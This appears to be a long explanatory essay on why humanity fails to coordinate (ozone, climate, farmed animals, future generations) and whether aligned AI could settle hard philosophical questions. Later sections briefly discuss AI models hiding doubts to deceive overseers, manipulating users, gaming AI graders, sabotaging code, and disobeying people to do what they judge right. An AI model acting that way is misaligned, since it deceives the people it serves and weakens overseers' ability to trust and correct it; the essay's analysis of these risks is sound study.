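The ozone layer protects life from the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and aerosol sprays, destroy it. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to restrict such chemicals. It is one of the few treaties that every country has ratified, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. UNEP's *Scientific assessment ozone layer depletion 2022* (2022) confirms that countries have phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances.

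The ozone hole over Antarctica was nevertheless the largest in a decade in 2026. Scientists blame an unusually strong polar vortex, a ring of winds that prolonged the damage. They estimate that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting substances were still at their 2000 peak, according to ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). Chlorine in the Antarctic stratosphere from these substances has fallen by about a third, according to Infobae's *La NASA monitoreó el agujero de la capa de ozono* (2026). The 2022 assessment, as summarised by NOAA, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 in most other places.

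Governments also agree on a climate goal. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, they promised to keep global warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. But the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) now considers it impossible to avoid going well past 1.5°C. According to UNEP figures reported in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), greenhouse gas emissions were about 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, almost the same as in 2024. To keep the overshoot as small as possible, countries would have to cut emissions by 18% by 2030 and 45% by 2035. Their pledges would cut them by 5% to 8% by 2030 and 11% to 15% by 2035. Current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100.

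The legal scholar Cass Sunstein explained much of the difference in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). American officials had estimated that controlling CFCs would cost the United States $21 billion and benefit it by about $1.4 trillion even if no other country took part, mainly by preventing skin cancer. A comparable estimate for the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, was $325 billion in costs and $12 billion in benefits. Many economists now think such early models understated the harm from warming, but the gap in incentives was very large. For the United States, controlling CFCs was like the version of the game in which it costs 1 to cut.

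The Montreal Protocol also gave other countries reasons to join. It restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed outside, and a Multilateral Fund described by WMO helps developing countries meet their obligations. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs and could sell substitutes, whereas nearly every part of the economy used fossil fuels.

The treaty's main weakness also fits this explanation. Governments set strict limits where substitutes were available, but they exempted ozone-depleting chemicals that manufacturers use to make other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, find that emissions from this use are slowing the recovery.

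Climate policy has had some success. Projected warming under current policies fell by about 1°C in the decade after 2015, according to Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming*. UNEP's summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), notes that solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and that climate policies do reduce emissions. Early subsidies in a few countries helped make solar power cheap, which lowered the cost of cutting emissions for everybody else. A country that acts first can therefore give others more incentive to cut emissions, even if it can't make them sign an agreement.

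Countries may also no longer fully share the aim. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* reports that the United States has left the Paris Agreement, that its president has called climate change a hoax, and that its emissions rose by far more than any other country's in 2025. So disagreement explains part of the failure. It can't explain all of it, because 124 countries have increased their emissions over the past decade and only 63 have reduced them, according to Down To Earth's *Emissions Gap Report 2026*, and most of the 124 still officially support the goal.

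### When those harmed have no voice

People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals for meat each year, by the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's count, and factory farms raise most of them. Better coordination among voters would not necessarily help these animals, because they can't vote.

Suppose a reform would cost people $10 billion a year and prevent animal suffering, a benefit we would value at $100 billion if we gave the animals' interests full weight. Selfish voters would reject it even if they could make perfectly reliable agreements with one another. It would pass only if voters gave the animals' interests at least a tenth of their full weight. When those harmed can't take part in politics, the outcome depends heavily on the moral views of everyone else.

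Factory farming is often cited as a wrong that people recognise but fail to stop, though philosophers, at least, haven't agreed that eating animals is wrong. In Bourget and Chalmers's 2020 survey, 48% thought it was permissible in ordinary circumstances to eat both meat and other animal products, about 27% rejected only meat, and 18% rejected both. But the question was about eating animals in general, and someone could accept meat from a well-run small farm and still condemn factory farms.

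Public opinion on farmed animals may be less united than surveys suggest. In a 2017 survey by the Sentience Institute, a US research organisation, 49% of American adults supported a ban on factory farming. In the European Union's 2023 Eurobarometer survey, 84% thought farmed animals should have better protection. Yet 75% of the Americans also said they usually bought products from humanely treated animals. That can hardly be true, since the institute estimates that about 99% of the country's farmed animals live in factory farms. Many respondents may have condemned factory farming without thinking they were paying for it.

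Referendums are a better test because their results have consequences. About 78% of voters in Massachusetts in 2016 and 63% in California in 2018 approved bans on selling eggs and some meat from tightly confined animals. Many of these voters must have been buying such products. That can be consistent, since a law affects how farms operate and one shopper's choice hardly does. But in 2022 about 63% of Swiss voters rejected a plan to end factory farming over 25 years, which would have set much stricter standards, including for imports.

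People broadly agree that farms should treat animals less cruelly, but not that they themselves should give up cheap meat. Cages in Europe are a fairly clear case of agreement without action. After 1.4 million people signed a petition, the European Commission promised in 2021 to propose a phase-out by the end of 2023, then missed the deadline. For factory farming as a whole, the lack of agreement matters at least as much as weak institutions, so not all 80 billion deaths are evidence that politics is the bottleneck.

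Future people are in a similar position, and digital minds could be too. Some reformers have created offices to represent future people.

### When promises don't bind the future

Parties who agree may still be unable to act on their agreement because they can't trust each other to keep a deal. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper he wrote at the Centre for the Governance of AI, Guive Assadi imagines two countries that agree the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war between them. They could avoid the war by giving the first country 60% of what they are disputing. But these resources would make it stronger, and it might then demand the rest. The second country may therefore prefer to fight now, even though both would be better off with a deal they could rely on.

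Assadi discusses a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues that countries joining an environmental treaty should deposit large sums, which they would lose if they broke it. The Paris Agreement requires no deposit, so the United States could leave without losing one. But a government will only hand over the money if it is already quite committed.

Within a country, an elected government can usually repeal what an earlier one enacted. Future generations have even less protection than a foreign state because they can't retaliate. In *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021), Tyler John and MacAskill propose four remedies:

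- research institutes and archivists inside government, to improve knowledge about the long term
- "posterity impact assessments" of how proposed laws would affect future people
- assemblies of randomly chosen citizens who deliberate on behalf of future generations
- a legislative chamber that represents future generations

Research and impact assessments help lawmakers who already care about the future, but other lawmakers can ignore them. A citizens' assembly has some public authority, and a legislative chamber could block bills. The more power such a body has, the more it matters that its members are right. They would have to decide, for example, whether future people would want a larger or smaller population, without being able to ask them. Present citizens might also use the chamber to pursue their own politics in the name of people who can't contradict them.

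Wales has gone further than most countries in requiring government to consider future generations. Its Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires public bodies to pursue seven goals and to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. It also created a commissioner who can review those decisions and make recommendations but can't overturn them. In 2019 the Welsh government cancelled a planned motorway that would have cost over £1 billion and that the commissioner had opposed. The First Minister cited both the cost and the environmental damage, so it is hard to tell how much difference the Act made.

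Evaluations have been lukewarm. The Auditor General for Wales found in 2020 that public bodies were beginning to work differently but needed to apply the Act more consistently. *No Time to Lose* (2025), from the same office, found examples of good practice but not the system-wide change lawmakers intended. The courts have not given the Act much force either. In 2019 a judge refused to let campaigners use it to challenge a school closure, ruling that its duties were too general and aspirational.

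Stronger offices have not lasted. In 2001, Israel created a parliamentary commissioner for future generations, who could demand information and ask for time to examine bills. Parliament let the office lapse after one term. Hungary's commissioner, who took office in 2008, could investigate complaints and intervene in court cases, but within four years a new government had merged the post into a general ombudsman's office with fewer powers. The Welsh commissioner may have survived partly because the post poses so little threat to the government. Three cases are too few to establish this, especially as Hungary's government was reorganising many institutions at the time.

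Independent central banks show that politicians can limit their own power for decades. But investors can sell a country's bonds as soon as its government interferes with the central bank, which gives the government an immediate reason not to. An office for future generations probably needs a similarly powerful group of living people who would lose something if it closed.

### Futures that nobody chooses

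In the cases so far, a country that contributed more than its share risked at most a small loss. Over long periods, a small disadvantage can also determine which societies remain. Suppose two societies start at the same size, and one grows by 2% a year while the other grows by 1% because it spends more on things it values. After 500 years, the second makes up less than 1% of their combined size.

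Assadi calls the result of such a process an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future could turn out well, because the definition concerns whether anyone could choose it, not whether it is good. The definition excludes compromises that leave everyone a little dissatisfied and competition that people set up for a purpose, such as elections.

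Assadi's main example is the rise of agriculture. Farming produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farming societies had more people and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers gradually had to move away, die or become farmers. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. Humanity never had a chance to compare the two ways of life and vote. On the podcast *Hear This Idea*, in an episode on whether humanity will choose its future, Assadi points out that no one from the period left a written record of not wanting to farm, but he finds this account plausible.

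Assadi's test is what people would have chosen beforehand, because those who survive a competition will often have come to like its results. Most people today, for example, would not want to undo the agricultural revolution. This test matters for digital minds, which could change from one copy to the next. Competition might favour minds that love work and have lost interest in music. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, they might lose consciousness because it did not help them do their jobs. In space, settlers who cared only about claiming more territory might expand faster than everyone who stopped to enjoy what they had.

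Modern life makes this seem far-fetched. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer, and those countries survive. But Assadi thinks present conditions may be unusual. The economy has been growing faster than the population, which leaves people with wealth to spend on whatever they like. The economist Robin Hanson calls this period a "dreamtime". It could end if technology approaches its physical limits while the population keeps growing, and the population could grow easily if much of it consisted of software. Slower technological change would also give competition more time to eliminate practices that put their followers at a disadvantage.

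Assadi considers three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future.

A world government with a monopoly on force could ban practices that are profitable but unwanted. It could form by consent or by conquest. Britain's share of the world economy rose from about 1% to about 15% with the Industrial Revolution, and a similar leap could take a country from 15% to 95%. AI might make such a concentration of power easier. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and even one that lasted a million years would cover only a small part of the time available.

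**Strong multilateral coordination.** Separate powers could jointly restrain themselves. To prevent overfishing, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, drew lots for fishing spots, moved one spot along each day and enforced the system themselves. Assadi also cites the campaign against CFCs. New technology might help if, for instance, rivals could build a machine together to enforce their treaty, but each side would have to trust the design. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote software for a fictional nuclear inspection, and the winning program looked innocent but could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead.

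If defence is much easier than attack, a society can safely ignore its competitors. Before ships could reach the Andaman Islands, the sea protected the hunter-gatherers who lived there from farmers. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies so completely that none can affect another.

If an evolutionary future is certain without any of these conditions, its probability is at least

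P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

Someone who puts these at 70%, 60% and 70% should think an evolutionary future at least 29% likely, provided humanity avoids extinction and AI takeover. To get the lower bound below 1%, they would need to put all three at about 20%. Assadi argues that ruling out such a future requires great confidence about several uncertain things, though he doesn't defend any particular numbers.

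The formula can be wrong in either direction. A world government makes choice possible but doesn't guarantee it, so the true probability could be higher than the bound. But competition may be too weak to determine everything, even if all three conditions are absent. Religions and constitutions have lasted for centuries without obviously being the most competitive ones available, and as long as competition leaves some things undetermined, people can choose part of their future.

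If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right that only a narrow range of futures would be mostly great, competition is unlikely to produce one of them by accident. Philosophical progress would then achieve little, because no one could use the answers. Still, Assadi is cautious about trying to prevent a future shaped by competition. It may not be possible, and the attempt could create other dangers, most obviously a tyrannical world government.

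### Compete now, choose later?

Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano have suggested, as a reason for optimism, that a group which cares about the distant future can behave exactly like its most ruthless competitor for as long as it has to. It can work hard, expand and save, then spend its gains on its real values once it is safe. Competition would eliminate impatient groups, but patient groups with very different values could all survive.

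This requires a time when they are safe, so it depends on defence eventually having the advantage. It also assumes that a group can keep its values unchanged while it competes, which may slow its growth. A group that wants its descendants to share its values has to check each new generation of minds before trusting it with power. A rival that doesn't care what its descendants want can skip the checks, try riskier designs and make copies more freely. If the checks reduce growth from 2% to 1% a year, the careful group ends up like the earlier society, with less than 1% of the total after 500 years.

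AI might make the checks easy to carry out. Assadi notes that AI systems need not age or die, can store complex information about values without errors accumulating, and could return to an earlier version if their goals drifted. If this works well, patience may be enough. But if advanced systems resemble today's neural networks, they may not understand their own workings well enough to guarantee that a successor shares their goals.

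Even a successful strategy of waiting would not help anyone harmed in the meantime. If competition involves creating billions of suffering digital minds, a patient group would have to create them too or fall behind. The strategy therefore appeals most to people who care mainly about how the universe ends up, and much less to anyone who thinks there are things we must not do on the way.

### Is global governance likely anyway?

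Coordination may improve without a deliberate plan. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, argue that several prominent theories of international relations predict some form of global governance. They mean institutions with accepted authority to settle disputes, which greatly reduce the risk of war between states and make cooperation much easier. This could be a world state or a close union of countries like the European Union.

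Realists believe states mainly seek security. After 1945, some concluded that nuclear weapons had made independence too dangerous, because even a small state could destroy a large one. Daniel Deudney, a more recent realist, expects states to accept shared controls under which no authority can use the most destructive weapons alone.

Constructivists think states also act on socially shared ideas such as honour. Alexander Wendt argues that people and nations want others to recognise them as equals. Those denied recognition will keep fighting for it, and their superiors gain little satisfaction from the respect of people they look down on. Wendt thinks only a world state can guarantee equal standing, so he expects one to emerge, probably within about 200 years.

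Liberals expect trade, international institutions and democracy to strengthen one another until war makes no sense. Jebari and Adler point out that trade grew from about 25% of world output in 1972 to about 63% in 2022. If such trends continue, they expect global governance within centuries rather than millennia.

The political scientist John Mearsheimer disagrees. He thinks institutions merely serve the interests of powerful states, and that oceans make it too hard for any state to dominate the world. Jebari and Adler reply that satellites, drones and cyberweapons have made distance less of an obstacle. They leave other liberals to answer his point about institutions, although it casts more doubt on the peaceful route. The American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement supports that point, because a country deeply involved in world trade left when its government no longer liked the terms.

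The agreement among three rival theories about the outcome is less impressive than it seems. They disagree about what drives states, so they can't all be right, and Jebari and Adler concentrate on the members of each school who expect global governance. Their conclusion would also fall short of what Assadi needs, because a union can prevent war among its members while leaving them free to compete economically, and economic competition alone might reshape digital minds. Institutions that take 200 years to develop may also arrive long after AI has settled the most important questions.

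### Is political will the bottleneck in AI safety?

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs a think tank that advises policymakers on AI, argues in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) that governments already know enough to act. For example, they still don't require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, although experts have long recommended it. Segerie believes most of the world's most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk, and notes that only 15 of 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation mentioned "superintelligence". He acknowledges that he has a stake in the argument because advocacy is his job. Events in 2026 partly support him. In June, an American executive order asked only for voluntary government access to new models, but the Commerce Department then used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two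 most advanced models until July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The government therefore has the power to act when it wants to. But Segerie also reports that Anthropic's Mythos model may have done more to alert politicians to cyberattacks than all the campaigners combined, and that a G7 ministerial declaration covered cyberattacks but left out loss of control over AI. This suggests that political will often follows evidence, and Segerie accepts that research demonstrating a danger can help create that will. Political will would also not be enough on its own. Segerie cites an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a strong international agreement would reduce the risk of AI takeover from about 45% to 19%, which leaves a large risk that better technical research might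 reduce. Segerie also mostly describes a failure to agree that the danger is real, which is a different problem from being unable to act on an agreement.

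## Would aligned AI supply the missing philosophical answers?

Governments can sometimes act once researchers have shown them a danger, but nobody yet knows how to do the research that would settle questions about consciousness or value. Many people hope that AI will do better on these questions than philosophers have. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, has doubted this for years. He thinks a good future requires correct answers to many hard philosophical questions, and that every known way of getting them in a world with advanced AI is likely to go wrong.

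### Five routes to the answers

Dai lists five ways things could turn out well, assuming the AI works properly in other respects.

People could solve the important problems first and build the answers into the AI. Philosophers have worked on these problems for centuries, and they would have to finish before companies build advanced AI.

People could instead solve metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and when it works. Mathematicians can state exactly what counts as a proof. If we understood philosophical reasoning equally well, we could program it into an AI and let the AI find the answers. But nobody has a comparable account of what makes a philosophical argument good, and finding one is itself a hard philosophical problem.

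An AI might also learn philosophical reasoning from people, or use simulations of people to work on the problems. Neither approach would require anyone to understand how philosophy works, but the AI could copy human mistakes, and it would have to reason well about questions unlike those it learned from.

Other people later suggested two more routes. Humanity could stop technological progress after developing AI but before settling space, and spend thousands or millions of years on philosophy (the long reflection). Every major power would have to stop without cheating. Alternatively, developers could build corrigible AI systems, which let their users correct them, and rely on some users to care about philosophy. The AIs would protect these users and get them a fair share of the universe until the users found the answers. This works only if enough users care, if their values survive years of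 contact with very persuasive machines, and if nobody's ignorance causes a disaster in the meantime.

Only one route has to work, so Dai can't justify pessimism just by showing that each is unlikely to. If each had an independent 20% chance of success, there would be a 67% chance that at least one would work. But the same obstacles block several routes. Competition between companies, for example, leaves less time to solve the problems in advance, makes a worldwide stop harder, and pushes companies to give users whatever they ask for. If one route fails, others probably will too, which makes Dai's pessimism more reasonable than it would be if the routes were independent.

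A commenter called Shmi objected that claims that only certain routes are possible usually show a lack of imagination. Dai replied that he had listed only the routes people had thought of so far, and that a problem is probably difficult if a long search has found only difficult solutions. Shmi accepted this as evidence but gave a counterexample from physics. Soviet physicists rejected an approach for years because of a mathematical flaw that seemed unavoidable. Others developed that approach into quantum electrodynamics, the most precise theory in physics, even though by Shmi's account it is still mathematically inconsistent. AI alignment might likewise succeed without complete philosophical foundations.

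### Would obedient assistants be enough?

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah was most optimistic about corrigible AI, which he thought might "just work". In his exchange with Dai, he predicted that researchers would solve alignment and that enough of the people overseeing AI systems would care about philosophy to get the questions answered. He was very uncertain, and thought the outcome depended more on people than on AI. Like Christiano, he expected that people who no longer worried about food, shelter or disease could deliberate for a long time and make progress, as long as they wanted to.

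A philosopher who now works on AI safety has suggested that AI assistants could speed up philosophical progress by mapping out every view on a question, the most serious objections to each, the replies to those objections, and the objections to those replies. Human philosophers can spend a whole career filling in a small part of this map, and later philosophers can't fully trust even that part because it may contain errors.

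Dai replied that the map grows exponentially. If every argument has three serious replies, ten rounds of replies produce 59,049 different lines of argument. Someone has to decide which are worth following, and philosophers who have read the same literature often disagree about what to conclude from it. People who can't read the whole map will be tempted to ask the AI for its conclusion, and would then depend on its judgement after all.

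Dai also worries that AI could corrupt people's values. One person might use an AI to manipulate another, or an AI might change its user's values by accident, perhaps just by asking the wrong question. Shah thought policymakers could deal with deliberate manipulation by changing people's incentives. To avoid accidents, cautious users could tell their AI about this worry, and it could hold back any risky question until they had worked out which ones were dangerous.

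But Dai doubted that most users would be cautious, and companies that compete for customers have to satisfy the reckless ones as well. If the AIs obeyed their developers instead, the developers would have enormous power, which could corrupt them too. Shah agreed that this was a problem.

They also disagreed about whether AI would widen the gap between technology and philosophy. Suppose a dangerous technology is a hundred years away at today's pace, and philosophers need thirty years to work out how to use it well. Without AI, they finish seventy years early. If AI makes technological research ten times as fast but philosophy only twice as fast, the technology arrives in ten years and the philosophy in fifteen. Society would then be less prepared than it would have been without AI, even though philosophy had sped up. Philosophers would have to work at least three times as fast to finish in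 time.

Dai expects the gap to widen, because technical ability is worth more to AI companies and because the most obvious way of using machine learning to speed up philosophy seems risky. Shah suspected that it might narrow. He suggested that humans are only just capable of philosophy, so AI may have more room to improve on them there. He called this intuition extremely fragile and probably wrong.

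Even if Shah is right about corrigible AI, people still have to want the answers. He was very pessimistic about an AI working on metaphilosophy if its operators saw no need for it. He therefore saw the task as social coordination, getting humanity, and above all the people who run the AIs, to agree that the problem is hard and needs solving.

### Can an AI be both aligned and good at philosophy?

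Dai has since found another reason for pessimism. A good alignment researcher, human or AI, has to think about what values are. Philosophers haven't settled this, so a competent researcher should be unsure. But then an AI researcher can't be certain that it ought to do what people want. If moral realism is true, for instance, people may want something wrong, and the AI may have a duty to refuse.

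Training an AI to be perfectly loyal could make it worse at philosophy. It might learn to avoid thoughts that could undermine its loyalty, or to accept whatever theory makes loyalty look right, such as a strong form of antirealism. It might also learn to deceive people by hiding its doubts. In any of these cases, it would be a poor guide to ethics.

One possible solution is to divide the work among three systems. One could do philosophical research without applying the results to itself, another could use that research to advise people on strategy, and a third could only follow instructions. The third system would need no opinion about the nature of values. But if the research concluded that obedience was wrong, someone would still have to decide how to respond, and a loyal adviser might not report the conclusion fairly.

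The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, believes alignment needs less philosophy than Dai thinks it does. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he distinguishes the ability to reason in ways people would endorse from the disposition to do so. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to have the ability by default, since a superintelligence would know how humans would extend their own ethics to a new case. He thinks it is harder to make the AI reason that way. He agrees that a good future probably depends on getting consciousness and metaethics right, but he thinks people only need to take the next few steps well and can settle those questions later. He also thinks an AI needs no subtle philosophy to recognise that it shouldn't kill everyone, escape from its developers' control or lie about its motives.

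Carlsmith makes an exception for manipulation. Advanced AIs will influence the people who work with them, sometimes in ways those people can't follow. To avoid manipulating them, an AI has to apply the concept of manipulation to cases no human has considered, and do so in a way that people would endorse. Its users can't safely judge the result, because a manipulated person may sincerely approve of what happened. Researchers can't wait for better AIs to help with this problem, because working with those AIs would expose them to the danger. Carlsmith's concern is close to Dai's worry about corrupted values, though Carlsmith thinks researchers can already make real progress on the problem.

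### What AI can do when nothing checks the answer

AI has recently made great progress on problems whose solutions a computer can check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name has helped solve long-standing mathematical problems and scored 98% on the fourth tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems. A computer can verify every step of a proof written in Lean, a language designed for this purpose.

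Lean could also check whether the conclusion of a philosophical argument follows from its premises. But as Chalmers explained, philosophers usually avoid a conclusion by rejecting a premise, and no program can check whether a moral premise is true. This also makes training harder, because developers can automatically reward a model for every correct proof, but somebody has to judge an essay on ethics. Carlsmith thinks ethics is harder in this respect than forecasting, where researchers can at least learn from past predictions with known outcomes.

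*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested AI models' judgement on a task with no automatic checker, choosing between AI-written proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and whose raters were strongly confident. The team estimates that another researcher would prefer the higher-scored proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

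Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance. Both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, so general ability doesn't seem to produce this kind of judgement.

With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction, so Fable 5 may have been little better than guessing, and the models that scored near 50% may be better than that. When the two proposals answered different research questions, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 69% of the time. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models comparing proposals on the same question give too much weight to how well each one answers it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

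The researchers also found the task hard. Their estimated agreement was only 53% before they discussed the proposals. After discussion, it rose to 68% for confident judgements, and to 77% when the team also excluded close cases. Philosophers may agree even less about which argument is better, which would make a reliable test of philosophical judgement even harder to build.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents, based on the literature of four areas of computer science up to 2025, with 2026 papers from the same communities. The agents were better at finding the directions a community was pursuing than at turning them into the concrete approaches it chose, and overall they fell well short of human taste. But the benchmark would also count a proposal as a mismatch if it was better than anything the community produced.

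Several tests are closer to philosophy:

- *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) has models judge critiques of philosophical arguments, including whether a critique attacks the argument's central claim. Newer and larger models generally do better. The paper considers the worry that safety training might make models less willing to question accepted ideas, but the ranking shows no sign of this. Models sometimes fail to reason carefully about a critique, and giving them worked examples prevents only some of these failures.
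- Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, test whether models understand theories about the nature and sources of law and can apply them in legal reasoning. Judges who hold different theories can reach different verdicts from the same statutes and precedents. A model could do well on such a test without having any idea which theory is right.
- *ArgBench* (2026) combines 46 existing tests of skill with arguments. Larger models tend to do better, especially at finding arguments in a text and reasoning about them. The hardest skill for models is judging how good an argument is.

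The first of these tests is the best evidence against Dai, because it suggests that philosophical judgement improves as models improve. It doesn't show that models are improving as fast at philosophy as at mathematics, and none of the tests can show whether a model would find moral truths that people have missed. The tests have no answer key for such questions, so they measure agreement with human judges or skill in using a theory that someone else supplied. If most people are badly wrong about ethics, a better philosopher might score lower on agreement with them.

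### Training a philosopher better than its teachers

Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, is more hopeful. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, he estimates about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. He thinks current models are better at philosophy than most undergraduates but worse than PhD students. Philosophy might improve quickly because it rarely has to wait for physical experiments.

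Adelstein's main argument is an analogy with evolution, which selected humans for survival and reproduction and gave them some philosophical ability as a side effect. Developers could aim at philosophical ability directly, so they should do better than evolution did. The argument assumes that human intuitions about hard questions are a form of knowledge, and people who doubt that there are moral truths will deny this. An AI that feels nothing might also fail to see why pain is bad. Adelstein replies that AIs pick up many human intuitions from their training data, and that if moral insight requires consciousness, people could build conscious AIs to do the philosophy.

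In one of Adelstein's plans, human philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason, whatever conclusions they reach, and developers use the grades to improve the AIs. The improved AIs then grade the next generation, and so on. The plan relies on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can write. Most people can see that Derek Parfit was a very good philosopher, for instance, even though they couldn't have written his books.

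Michael Dickens, in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, doubts that this ability is enough. Experts can tell that Immanuel Kant was a better philosopher than an undergraduate, but perhaps not whether he was better than Hume, and Dickens thinks humanity needs better philosophy than either produced. Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein for Forethought's podcast, was also sceptical that AIs could evaluate one another as well as the plan requires. If each generation had a 95% chance of grading the next one well, and nobody corrected a failure, the chance of twenty generations in a row grading well would be 36%.

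AI graders can also be gamed. Zvi Mowshowitz's (thezvi) review of OpenAI's newer model GPT-6.2 Astra, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, calls the model very intelligent but very unwise, partly because it struggles to work out what users want. He also finds it very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when that isn't what the user intended. This is one reviewer's impression of one model, but a ladder of AI graders would reward exactly this behaviour.

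Adelstein prefers a plan from Carl Shulman that relies less on graders. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to form beliefs in different ways. Some might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, and others to simple general principles. The developers would then test the AIs on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts and problems in mathematics and physics, and trust the best performers on philosophy.

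The answer depends on whether the same habits of thought work in science and philosophy. The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that philosophy is a science, and that it differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another. If he is right, an AI's success in other sciences is good evidence of its philosophical skill. Dai thinks philosophy is exceptional, because people understand how science works far better than how philosophy works. The difference may be greatest in ethics. Two AIs could make equally accurate predictions but start from different moral intuitions, and we couldn't tell from their record in physics which intuitions to trust.

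Adelstein would also look for agreement between AIs that reached their conclusions by different methods. This is a useful test if the AIs make different mistakes. But if they all learned from the same human writing, they could agree because they share its errors.

### Dickens's case for a pause

Dickens uses the term "post-alignment problems" for existential problems that AI may cause even if developers solve alignment. They include AI welfare, the misuse of AI, the gradual loss of human power and moral error. He thinks that if AI transforms the world within a decade, ordinary research won't solve these problems in time. He compares them to philosophical problems on which people have made little progress in 300 years. Most research addresses only one of these problems, but getting any one wrong could be catastrophic.

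So he looks for ways to make it more likely that somebody eventually solves them all. He considers four:

- Researchers could study which approach is best. Dickens's own essay is an example, but he thinks the value of such work falls quickly, because at some point people have to choose a plan.
- Governments could pause the development of frontier AI until people know how to solve the problems.
- Developers could build human-level AI, use it to work on the problems, and stop before they reach superintelligence. Dickens expects AI to become good at AI research before it becomes good at philosophy, so without a pause, superintelligence would probably arrive first.
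- Researchers could try to make superintelligent AI more likely to solve the problems itself. Philosophy is very hard to train for, Dickens knows of nobody working on this full-time, and companies would have to adopt whatever the researchers came up with.

Dickens prefers a pause, mainly because he has even stronger doubts about the other options. He thinks post-alignment problems make a better case for a pause than alignment does in one way, because companies are at least trying to solve alignment but mostly ignore the rest, apart from what he calls a weak effort by Anthropic on a few problems such as AI welfare. The case is weaker in another way, because most people don't care much about AI welfare or the suffering of wild animals and might not use the extra time to work on them. An aligned superintelligence might do better even if nobody told it to.

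Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* suggests why companies neglect such problems. It calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and illegible if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI while they know a legible problem is unsolved, but they may well release one with illegible problems. Suppose a company's model sometimes sabotages code and also distorts users' moral views, but the company knows about the sabotage and nobody there has thought about the distortion. Once researchers fix the sabotage, the company has no reason left to wait, so it releases the model sooner, with the other fault unfixed.

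Dai concludes in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* that the most important task is to make illegible problems legible. Someone who solves an obscure problem will struggle to get the solution into a real system, because the people in charge won't see why they need it. Dai lists the need for philosophically competent AI in *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize*, where he admits to some hopelessness about getting all of these problems across to the right people. His argument also assumes that leaders will wait once they understand a danger, but a company afraid of losing to a rival might release a model despite a risk that everyone can see.

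In the discussion under Dickens's essay, one reader argued that an AI with the right values would solve most of the other problems itself. This is true of value-aligned AI, but another commenter pointed out that almost everyone is working on AI that does what people want. Such intent-aligned AI would help with post-alignment problems only if people asked it to.

### Would people follow an AI's moral advice?

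Dickens also points out that solving philosophy is different from acting on the solution. He thinks nearly all moral philosophers condemn factory farming, for example, yet it continues. The 2020 survey of philosophers doesn't confirm that consensus, but the distinction doesn't depend on the example. If a superintelligence solved ethics and people rejected the answer, it would have to disobey them to do what was right.

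In Forethought's essay on convergence, Moorhouse and MacAskill expect AI to become better at ethical reasoning than any human. It could correct the factual mistakes and errors of logic that may cause much of today's moral disagreement. Everyone could have billions of simulated versions of themselves reflect for millions of years from different starting points. But Moorhouse and MacAskill give several reasons why people might not act on the results.

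Some people will want advice only within limits they have already chosen. Politicians pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, not whether it is mistaken. Someone with firm religious or environmentalist beliefs could ask an AI to reason from those beliefs without questioning them. Two people who did this with equally intelligent AIs could still disagree as much as they did before.

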